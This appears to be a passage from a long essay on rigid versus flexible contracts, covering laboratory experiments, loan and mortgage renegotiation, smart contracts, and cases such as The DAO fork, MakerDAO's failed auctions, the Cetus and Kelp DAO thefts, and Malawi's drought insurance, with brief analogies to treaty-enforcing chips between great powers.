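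Suppose a buyer wants a widget worth 20. It will usually cost the seller 10 to make, but there is a 20% chance that it will cost 16. Both will see the cost, but neither can prove it. Under a flexible contract, the buyer chooses a price between 10 and 16 once the cost is known. When the cost is 10, the buyer pays 10, and the seller, who hoped for 16, feels cheated of 6. If shading costs the buyer half that amount, the buyer gains 7 instead of 10. When the cost is 16, the buyer pays 16 and gains 4. On average, the flexible contract is worth

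0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.4

to the buyer. A rigid contract with a price of 10 prevents trade when the cost is high, but it causes no resentment and is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. With these numbers, the flexible contract becomes better only when the chance of a high cost exceeds about 43%.

The buyer can't solve this by being generous, because each extra dollar on the price prevents only 50 cents' worth of shading.

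*Contracts as Reference Points* (Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, 2011) tested the theory on 328 students in Zurich. The students played 15 rounds, each in a random group of two buyers and two sellers. The product was worth 140 to a buyer. It cost a seller 20 to make in the good state, which had an 80% chance, and 80 in the bad state.

Each buyer chose between a rigid contract with a single price and a flexible one with a price range up to 140. The sellers then competed in an auction that started at 35 and set either the fixed price or the bottom of the range. After both sides learned the cost, buyers with flexible contracts chose a price that at least covered it. Under rigid contracts, the price was too low for trade in the bad state, so each side received only 10.

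Finally, the seller chose normal or low quality. Low quality cost the seller 5 more and reduced the product's value to the buyer by 40, so sellers who cared only about money would never choose it. If all sellers were like that, buyers would earn 93 on average with a flexible contract and 86 with a rigid one. The actual results were quite different:

| | Rigid contract | Flexible contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
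| Average price in the good state | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Normal quality in the good state | 94% | 75% |
| Normal quality in the bad state | no trade | 70% |
| Buyer's average profit | 77.9 | 68.9 |
| Seller's average profit | 18.1 | 27.2 |

Sellers with flexible contracts received higher prices but delivered low quality more often. Buyers chose the rigid contract half the time overall, and its share rose from 38% in the first round to 56% in the last.

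But rigid contracts didn't increase the combined earnings of a buyer and a seller, which were about 96 under either contract. Rigidity avoided most of the shading but lost about as much by preventing trade in the bad state, and buyers did better mainly because sellers did worse. Fehr and colleagues acknowledge that the result also depends on the numbers they chose. Flexible contracts could have done better than rigid ones if the bad state had been more likely.

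A narrower price range removed much of the problem. In some sessions, the top of the range was 95 instead of 140, just enough to allow trade in the bad state. The rate of normal quality rose from 70% to 95% in that state, even though buyers paid slightly less, and from 75% to 81% in the good state. At the experiment's 80/20 odds, the rigid contract's advantage for buyers fell from about 10 points to between 2 and 3. This suggests that discretion causes less resentment when it covers only what the parties need to adjust.

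In other sessions, a random device rather than an auction set the contract terms. The prices followed the same distribution as before, but the rate of normal quality under rigid contracts fell from 94% to 84%, and buyers chose those contracts only 28% of the time. In a related experiment, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, in *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition*, told buyers the price before they chose a type of contract. The rate of normal quality under rigid contracts fell to 67%.

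An agreement between two great powers would be more like these versions. Neither can choose another superpower to deal with, so a government that comes to dislike a fixed term may not accept that the term was fair. It could then comply as poorly as the text allows, for example by giving inspectors as little help as possible.

None of these sessions allowed renegotiation. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder added it in *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?* and still found the basic effect. According to Hart, renegotiation made rigid contracts more efficient relative to flexible ones. When costs were high, buyers could offer a new price and trade went ahead, with some shading. When costs were low, sellers didn't expect a new offer and weren't upset when none came. Fixing a price and changing it only when it prevented trade therefore worked fairly well.

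Flexible contracts also became more efficient when buyers could explain in advance how they would set prices. In a somewhat different experiment, Jordi Brandts, Matthew Ellman and Gary Charness let people communicate freely, and flexible contracts did better than rigid ones. So the resentment may come partly from surprise, and talking can reduce it.

### Loans, roads and mortgages

Companies and their lenders renegotiate often. In *Renegotiation of financial contracts*, Roberts and Sufi (2009) followed 1,000 credit agreements that listed US companies signed between 1996 and 2005. They could observe the outcome of 853, and in about three-quarters of those the parties changed the amount, interest rate or maturity before the loan was due. For loans of more than three years, the figure was 96%. The average loan was for $450 million over 3.3 years, and the average renegotiation changed the amount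 by $193 million and the maturity by 2.1 years. Roberts's *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting* finds that the parties renegotiate a typical bank loan five times, or about every nine months.

Few of these renegotiations were rescues. Roberts and Sufi connect fewer than 18% of them to a missed payment or a breach of the loan's financial conditions. More often, different terms had become sensible because, for instance, the borrower's finances had improved or other sources of money had become cheaper. Most of the loans had no penalty for early repayment, so a borrower with a better offer could credibly threaten to leave.

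The original terms still mattered, because they affected who needed a new deal. About 73% of the contracts contained a pricing grid, a schedule that automatically changes the interest rate as the borrower's finances or credit rating change. A borrower in trouble would be happy to keep its old, low rate, but a grid raises the rate and so gives the borrower a reason to ask the lender for new terms. These contracts therefore combine an automatic rule with renegotiation, and the rule strengthens one side's position in the talks.

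Frequent renegotiation hasn't destroyed corporate lending, though the data can't show how many loans lenders refused because they feared it. Scott notes in *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts* that many parties write simple contracts and expect to renegotiate once they know more. They rely on reputation, repeated dealings and norms of reciprocity to keep each other honest. A company that will need another loan in three years has more reason to behave well than a state that expects a decisive advantage.

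Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014) estimate that adaptation costs make up 7.5% to 14% of the winning bid for highway paving contracts. These are the costs of changing a contract beyond the extra work itself, such as those from disrupted schedules, haggling and disputes. They are much larger than the markups that contractors can charge because of market power or private information.

In the 2007 draft, Bajari and colleagues use 414 paving contracts in California to explain how to detect these costs. A contractor who expects to make an extra dollar of profit from later changes should bid a dollar less to win the job. For some kinds of changes, they found that bids were about two dollars higher for each dollar of extra payment. Contractors apparently expected those changes to cost them more than they would be paid, and they passed the difference on to the state.

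Some of this cost comes from the changes themselves rather than from renegotiating them. Moving crews and reordering materials is expensive even when nobody disputes the change, and a ban on changes would leave the new road on unstable ground. Boston's "Big Dig" highway project had 12,000 contract changes and $1.6 billion in cost overruns, but the *Boston Globe* traced about $1.1 billion of that to deficient designs. Better plans would have saved much of this money, but a more rigid contract probably wouldn't have.

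The US subprime mortgage crisis offers some evidence on the effects of making renegotiation harder. A bank that keeps a mortgage can lower the payments itself if the borrower struggles to pay. In securitisation, a lender sells many mortgages into a pool owned by investors, and a company called a servicer collects the payments and deals with defaults on the investors' behalf. Piskorski, Seru and Vig (2010), in *Securitization and distressed loan renegotiation*, compared seriously delinquent loans of both kinds. The foreclosure rate was 3 to 7 percentage points lower for bank-held loans than for similar securitised loans, or 13% to 32% lower in relative terms.

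Adelino, Gerardi and Willen (2009), in *Why Don't Lenders Renegotiate More Home Mortgages?*, offer another reason why lenders foreclose, which applies even when nothing prevents them from renegotiating. Some delinquent borrowers would catch up without help, and others would default again even with it.

Suppose a foreclosure costs the lender $100,000 and a concession costs $50,000. Out of 100 delinquent borrowers, 30 would recover anyway, 30 would recover only with a concession, and 40 would default regardless. Offering everyone a concession saves $1.5 million on the borrowers it rescues, but gives away $1.5 million to those who don't need it. The lender also has to pay for delaying 40 foreclosures, so it loses money overall. It would gain by helping only the 30 borrowers who need a concession, but it can't tell who they are.

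This is a good explanation of why renegotiation was rare in general, but it doesn't by itself explain why banks foreclosed less on their own loans. Later research using direct data on loan modifications also found that banks modified their own loans more often, and that fewer of those borrowers defaulted again. Servicers typically had broad authority to modify securitised loans, but their contracts gave them financial incentives to foreclose instead.

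## What changes when a machine carries out the agreement?

A mortgage servicer can hold off on a foreclosure it thinks would be a mistake, but a program can do so only if its programmers anticipated the case and wrote an exception for it.

*Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* (Holden and Malani, 2019) gives a simple example of an unexpected event disrupting a contract. On Monday, a supplier agrees to deliver a widget on Friday for $100, and to pay the buyer $150 if it doesn't. On Tuesday, a hurricane destroys the supplier's factory.

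### A missed delivery in court and in code

Under an ordinary contract, the supplier still has its $150 on Friday, and the buyer has to decide whether to ask for it. Levy (2017) explains in *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart* that to enforce a contract, the wronged party must recognise and document the harm, show that the other side is responsible, perhaps sue, and then make sure that the money arrives. This takes knowledge, money and time. If the buyer sues, the court may decide that the contract implicitly excuses a supplier hit by a hurricane, or it may apply the text and award the $150.

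Now suppose the supplier has deposited $150 in a smart contract, which pays the buyer unless a shipping company records a delivery by Friday night. The buyer gets the money on Friday night without asking for it. The hurricane makes no difference, because nothing in the code refers to hurricanes. If the supplier thinks this is unfair, it is now the one that must work through Levy's list to get the money back.

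| | Court | Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must act first | The buyer, to get the money | The supplier, to get it back |
| Who holds the $150 during the dispute | The supplier | The buyer |
| What evidence counts | Whatever the court admits, including the hurricane | The shipping company's record |
| Who can forgive | The buyer, by doing nothing | The buyer, by returning the money |

Holden and Malani regard the code's literalness as an advantage. A computer reads a contract as a strictly literal judge would, and the parties can simulate what it will do before they sign, so they don't have to adjust the price for the risk of a surprising judgment. But they can only simulate events they think of, and they may overlook some, such as a hurricane.

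The evidence also has to reach the program, and Gans points out that whether it does depends on who holds it. Suppose a payment falls due when the buyer uploads a delivery receipt. A buyer who already has the goods would rather not pay and won't upload the receipt, so the seller needs to hold the proof of delivery.

Making checks cheaper can't rescue a deal if it costs the seller too much to prove the job was done. In Gans's model, a seller decides whether to do a job, and the buyer decides whether to check. Suppose the job costs the seller 40, proof of having done it costs another 20 if the buyer checks, and a seller caught without proof loses 100. Having done the job then saves the seller 80 when the buyer checks, so the buyer must check at least half the time to make the job worth its cost of 40. If each check costs 10, checking half the time adds an average of 5 to the cost of the deal.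 A blockchain that cut the cost of a check to 1 would reduce that to 0.5. But if proof cost 70, an honest seller who was checked would spend 110 to avoid losing 100, and the deal would fail however cheap the checks were.

### Vague terms and unenforced ones

Sklaroff fears that code will take away the vague terms and the freedom to forgive that he values in ordinary contracts. On a public blockchain, a program must give the same result on every computer that runs it, so a term that reasonable people might read differently, such as "commercially reasonable efforts", won't run.

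Even blockchain companies use vague terms with each other. Ripple, a payments company, gave the software consortium R3 an option to buy 5 billion units of the digital currency XRP at $0.0085 each. In return, R3 was to help Ripple's business and negotiate in good faith over a longer partnership. By the time they sued each other in 2017, XRP had risen to about $0.20, so the option was worth almost $1 billion. Ripple complained that R3 had made too little effort, and R3 replied that Ripple had no right to cancel the option on its own.

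A smart contract would have let R3 take the currency at once. Sklaroff doubts that Ripple would have signed one, because no program can check good faith. That is probably right, but R3 could see the dispute as a reason to want a smart contract, because a company whose promise has become a billion dollars more expensive to keep has a strong incentive to find fault with its partner.

Sklaroff's example of flexible enforcement is a vendor who ships poor goods and wants to make up for it by giving the customer another 60 days to pay. A phone call is enough with a paper contract, but he argues that with a smart contract the parties need a new program unless the old one already allows for the extension. Writing the new program raises further questions, such as what happens if the next shipment is poor too.

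The vendor could still give the customer more time by letting the program collect the payment and then lending the money back for 60 days. But the customer would need to have the money on the due date, and a customer who wants more time may not have it.

Sklaroff finds support in the history of electronic data interchange, or EDI, which lets companies' computers exchange orders and invoices in a standard format. It grew out of work at IBM in the late 1960s, and by the early 1990s about 15,000 firms used it. Enthusiasts predicted that computers would soon negotiate contracts by themselves. That didn't happen, but commentators noticed that EDI contracts had produced no lawsuits in four decades.

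Some of them credited the precision of the code, but Sklaroff credits the people who used it. Firms usually set up EDI with partners they already trusted, and the connection was expensive enough that neither wanted to lose it over a quarrel. They could easily change the system, and their managers could still make concessions. Many also signed a paper agreement about how to use the system.

The absence of lawsuits fits both explanations. EDI also automated the paperwork around a deal more than the deal itself, so its history is weak evidence about programs that move assets irreversibly. It does suggest that firms can automate a lot without giving up their discretion. Sklaroff accepts that this is possible on private blockchains too, where an operator such as a bank can reverse a transaction. But then the parties have to trust the operator.

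Levy focuses on what people use contracts for. People often include terms that no court would enforce. A landlord may put an invalid clause in a lease, or a couple may sign a prenuptial agreement with a financial penalty for infidelity, which many courts would ignore. These clauses still affect behaviour, because one side doesn't know they are invalid or because both sides want to make their expectations clear.

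People also leave terms vague on purpose. In a 1963 study, Stewart Macaulay found that businessmen did this even when a lot of money was at risk. Haggling over remote possibilities suggested a lack of trust and could lose them the sale. People with good legal claims often choose not to press them. Many divorcing couples settle custody between themselves, knowing they could go to court if the talks failed.

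Code fits badly with these habits, though not all of them deserve protection. The landlord's invalid clause works by misleading the tenant. If the landlord could code the clause, with the tenant's deposit in escrow, it would work even on a tenant who knew it was invalid.

Levy expects automation to help some poor people and hurt others. Somebody who can't afford to sue would benefit from a program that pays without a lawsuit. But the cost of enforcement gives people who fall behind more time to pay. Some subprime car lenders have installed devices that let them disable a car remotely as soon as the borrower misses a payment. A lender who had to send somebody to collect the car might have waited a week.

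### When adapting costs more than enforcing

In *Smart contracts vs incomplete contracts*, Vatiero argues that code can save money on enforcement but lose more when the contract has to be adapted. He imagines a rented car that won't start if the driver's digital wallet can't cover the payment. The car's owner has an accident at work and needs to get to a hospital. Both the owner and the driver want to use the car, but the wallet is empty, so it won't start until they change the contract or write a new one. Under an ordinary contract, they would drive first and settle the money later, and a court would probably excuse the missed payment.

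Courts can also repair a term that has gone wrong. The aluminium company Alcoa's contract with Essex tied the price to an index of wholesale prices. When oil prices jumped in 1973 and 1974, Alcoa's electricity costs rose much faster than the index, and a court ruled that the price should reflect those costs. Vatiero considers this an efficient repair. But Essex lost the price it had bargained for, and a firm that expects courts to do this can't rely as much on an agreed price when it decides how much to invest.

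Vatiero accepts that courts are slow, expensive and sometimes wrong, so code may be cheaper in countries where courts work badly. If a smart contract saves 5 in expected legal costs but costs 2 more to write, it is worth using when the expected loss from events it handles badly is less than 3. A loss that small is plausible for a sale that takes a day, but less so for a contract that lasts for years.

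Great powers have no court to enforce or repair their agreements, so they have no court costs to save. By automating enforcement, they would give up their freedom to overlook a breach or to wait for an explanation before responding.

### The case for a program that nobody can stop

Gans is more hopeful about deals in which a few easily checked facts can stand in for one that is hard to check. He considers a sale between strangers in different countries. A buyer who pays first may receive an inferior product, and a seller who ships first may never be paid. Escrow can deal with non-payment if the program releases the buyer's money when the shipping company's system records a delivery.

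The program still doesn't know whether the product is any good, so Gans adds a challenge procedure similar to the one in Maskin and Tirole's scheme. To change his numbers slightly, suppose that the right product is worth 30 to the buyer and costs the seller 10. An inferior one is worth nothing and costs 5. The price is 15, and these are the rules:

1. A buyer who complains can return the product for a refund plus 5 in compensation, unless the seller challenges the complaint.
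2. If the seller challenges, the buyer pays the seller 6. The buyer can then either keep the product at a reduced price of 10 or return it for the refund and compensation.
3. If the buyer returns it after a challenge, the seller also pays 12 to a third party.

A buyer who lies about a good product will want to keep it after a challenge, so he pays 16 instead of 15. A buyer with a worthless product will return it, so a seller who challenges an honest complaint only loses more money. Neither gains by lying, and the seller does best to ship the right product. The program has to track payments, messages and one returned parcel, but it never has to judge quality.

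This works only if both sides know the quality. Suppose a good product breaks in transit and the seller doesn't believe the buyer's complaint. The seller challenges the complaint, the buyer returns the product, and the seller loses 11 on top of the cost of making it, although nobody lied.

Gans also assumes that the two parties can't renegotiate. He reasons that strangers who had no way to enforce their first deal would have no way to enforce a new one. But if one smart contract can enforce the first deal, another might enforce the second.

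Holden and Malani want to stop renegotiation between large firms, which could easily arrange it. They argue that courts can't reliably tell a sensible change from a hold-up. In a 1902 case, a company had hired fishermen in San Francisco for $50 a season plus two cents per salmon. Once they were in Alaska, the fishermen refused to work unless the $50 was raised to $100, and the company agreed. One court enforced the new wage, and a higher court reversed that ruling. Debora Threedy, a law professor who later studied the case, found that the courts hadn't fully understood the facts.

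Holden and Malani illustrate their solution with invented numbers for a sale of glass by Corning to Apple. Each company can invest 5 before they trade. Apple's investment raises the value of the glass from 32 to 40, and Corning's investment lowers its own cost from 16 to 10. If both invest, the total gain is 40 − 10 − 5 − 5 = 20. But if they expect to bargain over the price later and split the gains evenly, Apple expects only 4 in return for its 5, and Corning only 3. So neither invests, and the total gain is only 32 − 16 = 16.

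In 1994, Philippe Aghion and two co-authors designed a remedy that sets rules for the bargaining. Apple makes one final offer. If Corning doesn't like it, it can insist on a default trade, in which it receives 23⅓ and has a 5/6 chance of having to supply the glass. Cutting its costs by 6 makes this default worth 5 more to Corning, just enough to pay for the investment. (A real contract would offer slightly more, to make sure Corning invests.) Apple offers Corning the equivalent of the default and keeps the rest, including the full 8 that Apple's own investment adds.

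Apple might spoil this by refusing the default trade, or by making another offer after its final one. Holden and Malani's program would then send a large amount of Apple's money to random blockchain accounts and publish the keys to them, so that anybody could take it. The program wouldn't pay the penalty to Corning, because that would distort Corning's incentives. No court could reverse the transfer. If a court ordered Corning to compensate Apple, the program could increase the penalty by the same amount.

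The companies must know the relevant costs and values well enough to choose the default. Holden and Malani say that companies without this knowledge can only ban renegotiation altogether and accept the inflexibility. The companies must also agree about the values when the time comes, because even a tiny disagreement can create additional equilibria in which they invest too little.

### Can the parties undo the code together?

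Two parties who agree can renegotiate a smart contract, although people often claim otherwise. Even if they can't change the program itself, they can let it run and sign another contract that reverses its effects. Holden and Malani explain how. Suppose the program requires Apple to pay Corning 25 for glass, but Corning has since agreed to accept 20. Apple pays the 25, and the program records full performance. Apple then buys a second batch, which would normally also cost 25, for 20, and the discount makes up for the extra 5 it paid on the first.

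To catch this, the program would need access to both companies' accounts and messages. Holden and Malani think the companies would grant it, but admit that the program could miss a conversation between two employees. The program would also have to tell a disguised refund from an ordinary discount. A ban on second sales would prevent honest trade, and a ban on lower prices would cause trouble if Corning's costs fell. Gans doubts that a blockchain could rule out renegotiation when the stakes are high.

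But why would Corning accept the lower price? If Apple faces a heavy penalty for refusing to trade, Corning can ignore its threats to refuse. The example even survives some open renegotiation. Suppose Corning can still insist on the default trade, but nothing stops the two from bargaining further. They will agree to trade for certain instead of with a 5/6 chance, and split the extra gain. The shares of their investments' benefits that Corning and Apple keep are then

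Corning: (5/6 + ½ · 1/6) × 6 = 5.5

Apple: (5/6 + ½ · 1/6) × 8 ≈ 7.3

Both figures are above 5, so both companies still invest. With these numbers, preventing Apple from walking away alone matters much more than preventing the two companies from changing the deal together. This isn't true of every design, because a side agreement would defeat a program that deters lies by threatening to destroy something valuable.

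Side agreements work best with money, because one payment can cancel another. They don't help if the parties need something that only the program can release. If the two governments in the malware example had no way to sign a new rule, their chips would still block the defensive model no matter how much they paid each other. They could build unlocked chips together, but probably not before the malware had done its damage.

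Other people can also prevent two parties from undoing a penalty or changing a rule. Apple and Corning can't recover a penalty that strangers have already taken. If ten states have agreed to a cap and their chips accept only rules that all ten have signed, two of those states can't raise the cap by themselves.

Sometimes the program acts too fast for the parties to renegotiate. Vatiero's driver and owner could write a new contract, but not while one of them needs to get to a hospital. If a programmed sanction takes effect within seconds, the parties can only negotiate compensation afterwards.

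Distrust is a further obstacle for rivals, because neither can rely on the other's informal promise to reverse what the machine does.

Outsiders may be able to change a program that the parties can't. The people who run a blockchain can change its rules or undo past transactions if enough of them agree. Vatiero cites 2016 figures showing that four groups controlled more than 53% of the computing power behind Bitcoin and three controlled 61% of the power behind Ethereum, the main blockchain for smart contracts. He imagines buyers banding together to cancel the fines in their contracts with suppliers. If suppliers feared this, they would invest less, just as they would if they expected a hold-up.

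A program that controls the assets is therefore most rigid when one party wants to leave and the other doesn't. This rigidity protects investments, and it is most useful to rivals with no court above them. Two parties who both want a change can often get one if only money is involved and they have time to talk. But a program that allowed every change both sides accepted would still allow hold-up, because the victim accepts too, as the company in Alaska did when it agreed to the higher wage. Locks and speed can prevent such deals, but they also stop two governments that both want to repair their hospitals.

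## What happened when code met events its authors had not foreseen?

No two governments have yet been locked out by their own chips, so the closest evidence comes from blockchains, where programs have held large sums for about a decade, and from an insurance policy that paid according to a computer model. In several well-known cases, the automated system produced a result that almost nobody wanted, and people had to work out whether anyone could change it.

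### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. Investors bought voting tokens with ether, Ethereum's currency, and could withdraw their share by splitting off into a new fund. The terms on its website gave the code priority over any description of it in ordinary language.

On 17 June 2016, a hacker exploited a flaw in the code and took about a third of the fund's money, according to LexBlog. The law firm Travers Smith, in *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, puts the loss at 3.6 million ether, then worth $50 to $60 million. Under the fund's own terms, this was arguably not a theft, since the code permitted every step. A week later, the Ethereum developer Szilágyi wrote in *DAO Wars* (2016) that people disagreed even about whether there was a problem to fix.

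Nobody had the authority to return the money, but the fund's rules locked the ether in any newly split-off fund for several weeks, so the hacker couldn't spend it at once. Developers first planned to have miners, whose computers process the transactions, refuse any from the hacker. They dropped this plan when researchers found it would expose the network to attack. The remaining option was a hard fork, a new version of Ethereum's software that would move the ether once, in breach of the normal rules. A fork works only if people choose to install it, and the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, declined to choose for them. Wilcke (2016) wrote on the foundation's blog, in *To fork or not to fork*, that no decision was the right one. According to Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done*, 87% of the votes by ether holders favoured the fork, though the votes represented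 only a small share of all ether.

The fork happened on 20 July, 33 days after the theft and a day before the deadline. In *Hard Fork Completed*, Buterin (2016) reports that the fork moved about 12 million ether into a recovery contract and that roughly 85% of miners adopted the fork. The total is larger than the amount stolen because it includes ether that friendly hackers had drained from the fund to keep it safe, which Fortune (2016) describes as stealing the money back. Investors who accepted the fork could recover everything they had put in.

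A minority thought a ledger was worth little if a majority could rewrite it. They kept running the old version, now known as Ethereum Classic, in which the hacker kept the money. Anyone who had owned ether before the split now owned coins on both chains. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) committed the foundation's resources to the new chain but said the foundation had never opposed other people running the code. The split let each side keep a working version of the ledger it wanted, which two governments that disagree about a treaty can't do.

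### MakerDAO's auctions

MakerDAO is a lending program on Ethereum. A borrower locks up ether and receives Dai, a token meant to be worth one dollar. If the price of ether falls too far, the program auctions the borrower's ether to repay the loan. If someone has borrowed 100 Dai against ether now worth $150, a working auction sells enough ether to cover the debt and a 13% penalty, and the borrower gets back the remaining $37 of ether.

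The price of ether crashed on 12 March 2020. MakerDAO's *Vault Compensation Poll* (2020) explains that the crash caused so much traffic on Ethereum that MakerDAO's price data sometimes failed to update. High transaction fees hindered the automated bidders, which also ran short of Dai. Many auctions therefore ended with a winning bid of zero. In such an auction, the borrower in the example would have lost all $150 worth of ether, and the program would have had nothing to cover the loan.

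The program did what its authors had written, which was to sell to the highest bidder. They had assumed that bidders would compete.

MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* reports that owners of MKR, a token that carries votes on how the program works, quickly voted to adjust the auctions. The failed auctions had left a shortfall of about 5.4 million Dai. An existing rule dealt with this quite well by creating new MKR and selling it, at the expense of everyone who already owned some.

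The borrowers did worse. A vote in April favoured refunds, but on 22 September, more than six months after the crash, 65% of votes were for no compensation. CoinDesk put the borrowers' losses at $8.33 million. The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) gives a much lower figure of up to $2.5 million, measured against what borrowers would have received if the auctions had worked. The larger figure seems to count all the ether that was sold for nothing, much of which would have gone to repay loans anyway.

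Only 38 voters took part in September, and a few large holders dominated. CoinDesk (2020) also notes that every compensation option would have used newly created MKR, so the voters would have paid for it themselves. They may have thought that borrowers had accepted the risk, but they were hardly neutral. According to The Defiant's *Maker Votes to Not Compensate Black Thursday Victims*, hundreds of borrowers had lost all their collateral, and some pursued a class action.

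### The Cetus theft on Sui

Cetus is an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Under Sui's normal rules, only someone with an account's private key, a kind of secret password, can move its coins. On 22 May 2025, attackers exploited a flaw in Cetus's code and took about $223 million. CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack* reports that the attackers moved roughly $61 million to Ethereum before Sui's validators, the operators who process its transactions, blocked their accounts, with the other $162 million still on Sui.

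The validators could freeze this money by ignoring the attackers' transactions. To give it back, they needed to change Sui's software so that the coins could move without the attackers' signature. Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025) describes how validators voted on the change, each with a weight that depended on the coins people had entrusted to it. The foundation had scheduled a week for the vote but closed it after two days, when validators with 90.9% of the weight had voted yes. Cetus covered the rest of the loss with its own reserves and a loan from the foundation.

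The decision took a week, compared with 33 days for The DAO. According to The Defiant, less than 1% of validators voted against, probably because they were worried about decentralisation. Those worries seem reasonable, since validators who can block a thief's account can also block anyone else's.

### Arbitrum's council

Arbitrum is a network built on top of Ethereum to make transactions cheaper and faster. Its users also need a private key to move coins, but a Security Council can rewrite the network's core code immediately if nine of its twelve members agree.

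On 18 April 2026, attackers forged a message that a service called Kelp DAO relied on and stole tokens worth about $292 million. They moved ether worth about $71 million to Arbitrum. Late on 20 April, Eastern time, Arbitrum's Security Council, whose own notice gives the date as the 21st, moved that ether to an address the thieves couldn't use (The Block, *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit*, 2026). In a single transaction, the council gave itself the power to act as the owner of any address, used that power once, and removed it. One member said the council had acted after "countless hours of debates" and with input from law enforcement.

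Most people who replied to the council's notice, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), approved of the rescue but worried about the precedent. Robby Greenfield pointed out that nothing restricted the new power to recovering stolen money. Others asked who could request such an action and what conditions would justify bypassing a vote. The council had published no criteria. Greenfield also noted the opposite problem at Aave, a lending service affected by the same theft, where voting was too slow to adjust loans before the damage spread.

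Arbitrum needed only nine people to freeze the ether, but releasing it required a vote of the network's token holders. On 25 April, Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Approve Release of Frozen ETH* to use the ether to compensate the victims, and estimated that the process would take 49 days. Some who replied worried that such a long wait could cause trouble for people with open positions on Aave. Some voters wanted a guarantee that victims on Arbitrum would be repaid in full before anyone else received a share, and others wanted protection from lawsuits.

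People who had won terrorism judgments against North Korea years earlier, but had not been able to collect, then went to court. They argued that North Korean hackers had carried out the theft and that the ether should therefore go to them. On 1 May they obtained an order that restricted Arbitrum from moving it. The Block's *Aave fights court-ordered $73 million ETH freeze* (2026) reports Aave's reply that a thief does not own what he steals. A preliminary vote a week after the order showed 91% support for the release. The court eventually let the ether move to Aave, but according to The Defiant it reserved its decision on who could claim it. A forum notice of 26 May 2026 says the binding vote was due to end on 28 May, 40 days after the theft, and the network's rules require a wait of at least 18 more days after any such vote.

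A court order would have achieved little while the ether was in the thieves' wallet, but once the council had shown that people could move it, a judge could give orders to those people.

An override can also help thieves. On 1 April 2026, less than three weeks before the Kelp theft, attackers tricked members of another security council, at the exchange Drift, into signing approvals in advance. They then used the council's powers to take about $285 million in twelve minutes.

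### One theft under several sets of rules

A much larger theft later in the year showed that the chance of freezing stolen assets depends on who controls them. On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in around 20 minutes. Some of it was in tokens whose issuers promise to redeem them for dollars and can block any wallet. Two of these issuers, Tether and Circle, froze about $1.8 billion within 40 minutes, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), which relies on the analytics firm TRM Labs. The hackers still held about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, which have no issuer that could freeze them. *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds* (Martin, 2026) reports that Binance froze around $3 billion in all.

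The next day, Arbitrum's council used its override again, seizing 8,425 ether and about 74.6 million of the network's own tokens, according to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026). In early December, token holders were still voting on whether to return them to Binance.

The FBI also asked THORChain's operators, who run a service for swapping coins between blockchains, to block the stolen money. A co-founder replied that they had only public information. The news site TokenPost, cited by the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒 (2026), pointed out that this didn't really address the request, which was to stop transactions, not share data.

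These figures probably make freezing look more effective than it was. 品傳媒 reports that the FBI saw the hackers converting most of what they stole into ether, so some of the $2.4 billion may have started out as coins that an issuer could have frozen.

### Malawi's drought insurance

Malawi paid a little under $5 million for drought insurance for the 2015–16 growing season from African Risk Capacity, an insurer set up through the African Union. A computer model used satellite rainfall data to estimate how many people the drought would affect, and the insurer would pay if the estimate passed a set level. Using a model instead of field inspections is supposed to make payment fast and prevent arguments about the size of the loss.

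Malawi's president declared a state of disaster in April 2016 after the rains failed. About 6.5 million people needed food aid, but the policy paid nothing because the model's estimate was far below the level required for a payout.

The insurer agreed to investigate and found that the model was based on a slow-maturing maize, while many farmers had switched to a variety that matures faster and needs rain at different times. Once the model used the right crop, the policy paid about $8.1 million. The insurer announced the payout in November 2016, and the money arrived in January 2017, about nine months after the declaration. The charity ActionAid argued that this was too little, too late. The payout was small compared with the emergency plan, which cost nearly $400 million.

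The rule was clear but wrong because it relied on a fact about farming that nobody had thought to update. No code prevented the insurer from correcting the mistake. If a smart contract using the same model had held the premium and the payout, it would have returned the money to the insurer at the end of the season, and Malawi would have had to ask for it back.

The insurer had good reason to be generous, since it wanted African governments to keep buying its policies. But it can't review every season in which a client is disappointed. If it did, it would have to charge more and would pay as slowly as an ordinary insurer.

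### How the rescues compare

| Case | Who could change the result | Time until they decided | What the victims got |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The DAO | Everyone who ran Ethereum's software | 33 days | All their ether |
| MakerDAO | Holders of MKR | 194 days | No compensation |
| Cetus | Sui's validators | Freeze within hours, vote after 7 days | $162 million of $223 million from the freeze |
| Kelp DAO | Nine of twelve council members, then all token holders | Freeze after about 2 days, binding vote open until day 40 | $71 million of $292 million frozen, with ownership in dispute |
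| Malawi | The insurer | About 7 months after the disaster declaration | $8.1 million |

Speed mattered a great deal in the thefts because people could save only the money still within their reach. The rescue of The DAO's stolen money was the slowest, but also the most complete. The rescuers had a month to act only because The DAO's programmers had written a delay into the code for another purpose.

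The outcome also depended on who would pay. The votes on Cetus and Kelp passed with about 90% support, and most voters gave up nothing by returning a thief's money. MakerDAO's voters would have had to pay the victims themselves, and they refused. The cases differ in other ways, so this isn't proof, but it is what one would expect if people use discretion partly in their own interest.

Thefts are probably an easy test of discretion, because nearly everyone agrees who is in the wrong and the thief usually has no say. If a similar emergency hit the two powers that had capped their training runs, the power that didn't want the cap lifted would hold one of the two signatures, so MakerDAO's vote is a better guide to that situation than the vote on Sui.

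All these cases are also famous because something went wrong, while loans that a program closed correctly are rarely written about. African Risk Capacity itself had paid about $26 million to Senegal, Niger and Mauritania after a drought in 2014, with far less controversy. The benefits of rigid code are even harder to observe, since they include deals that people made only because they knew nobody could interfere.

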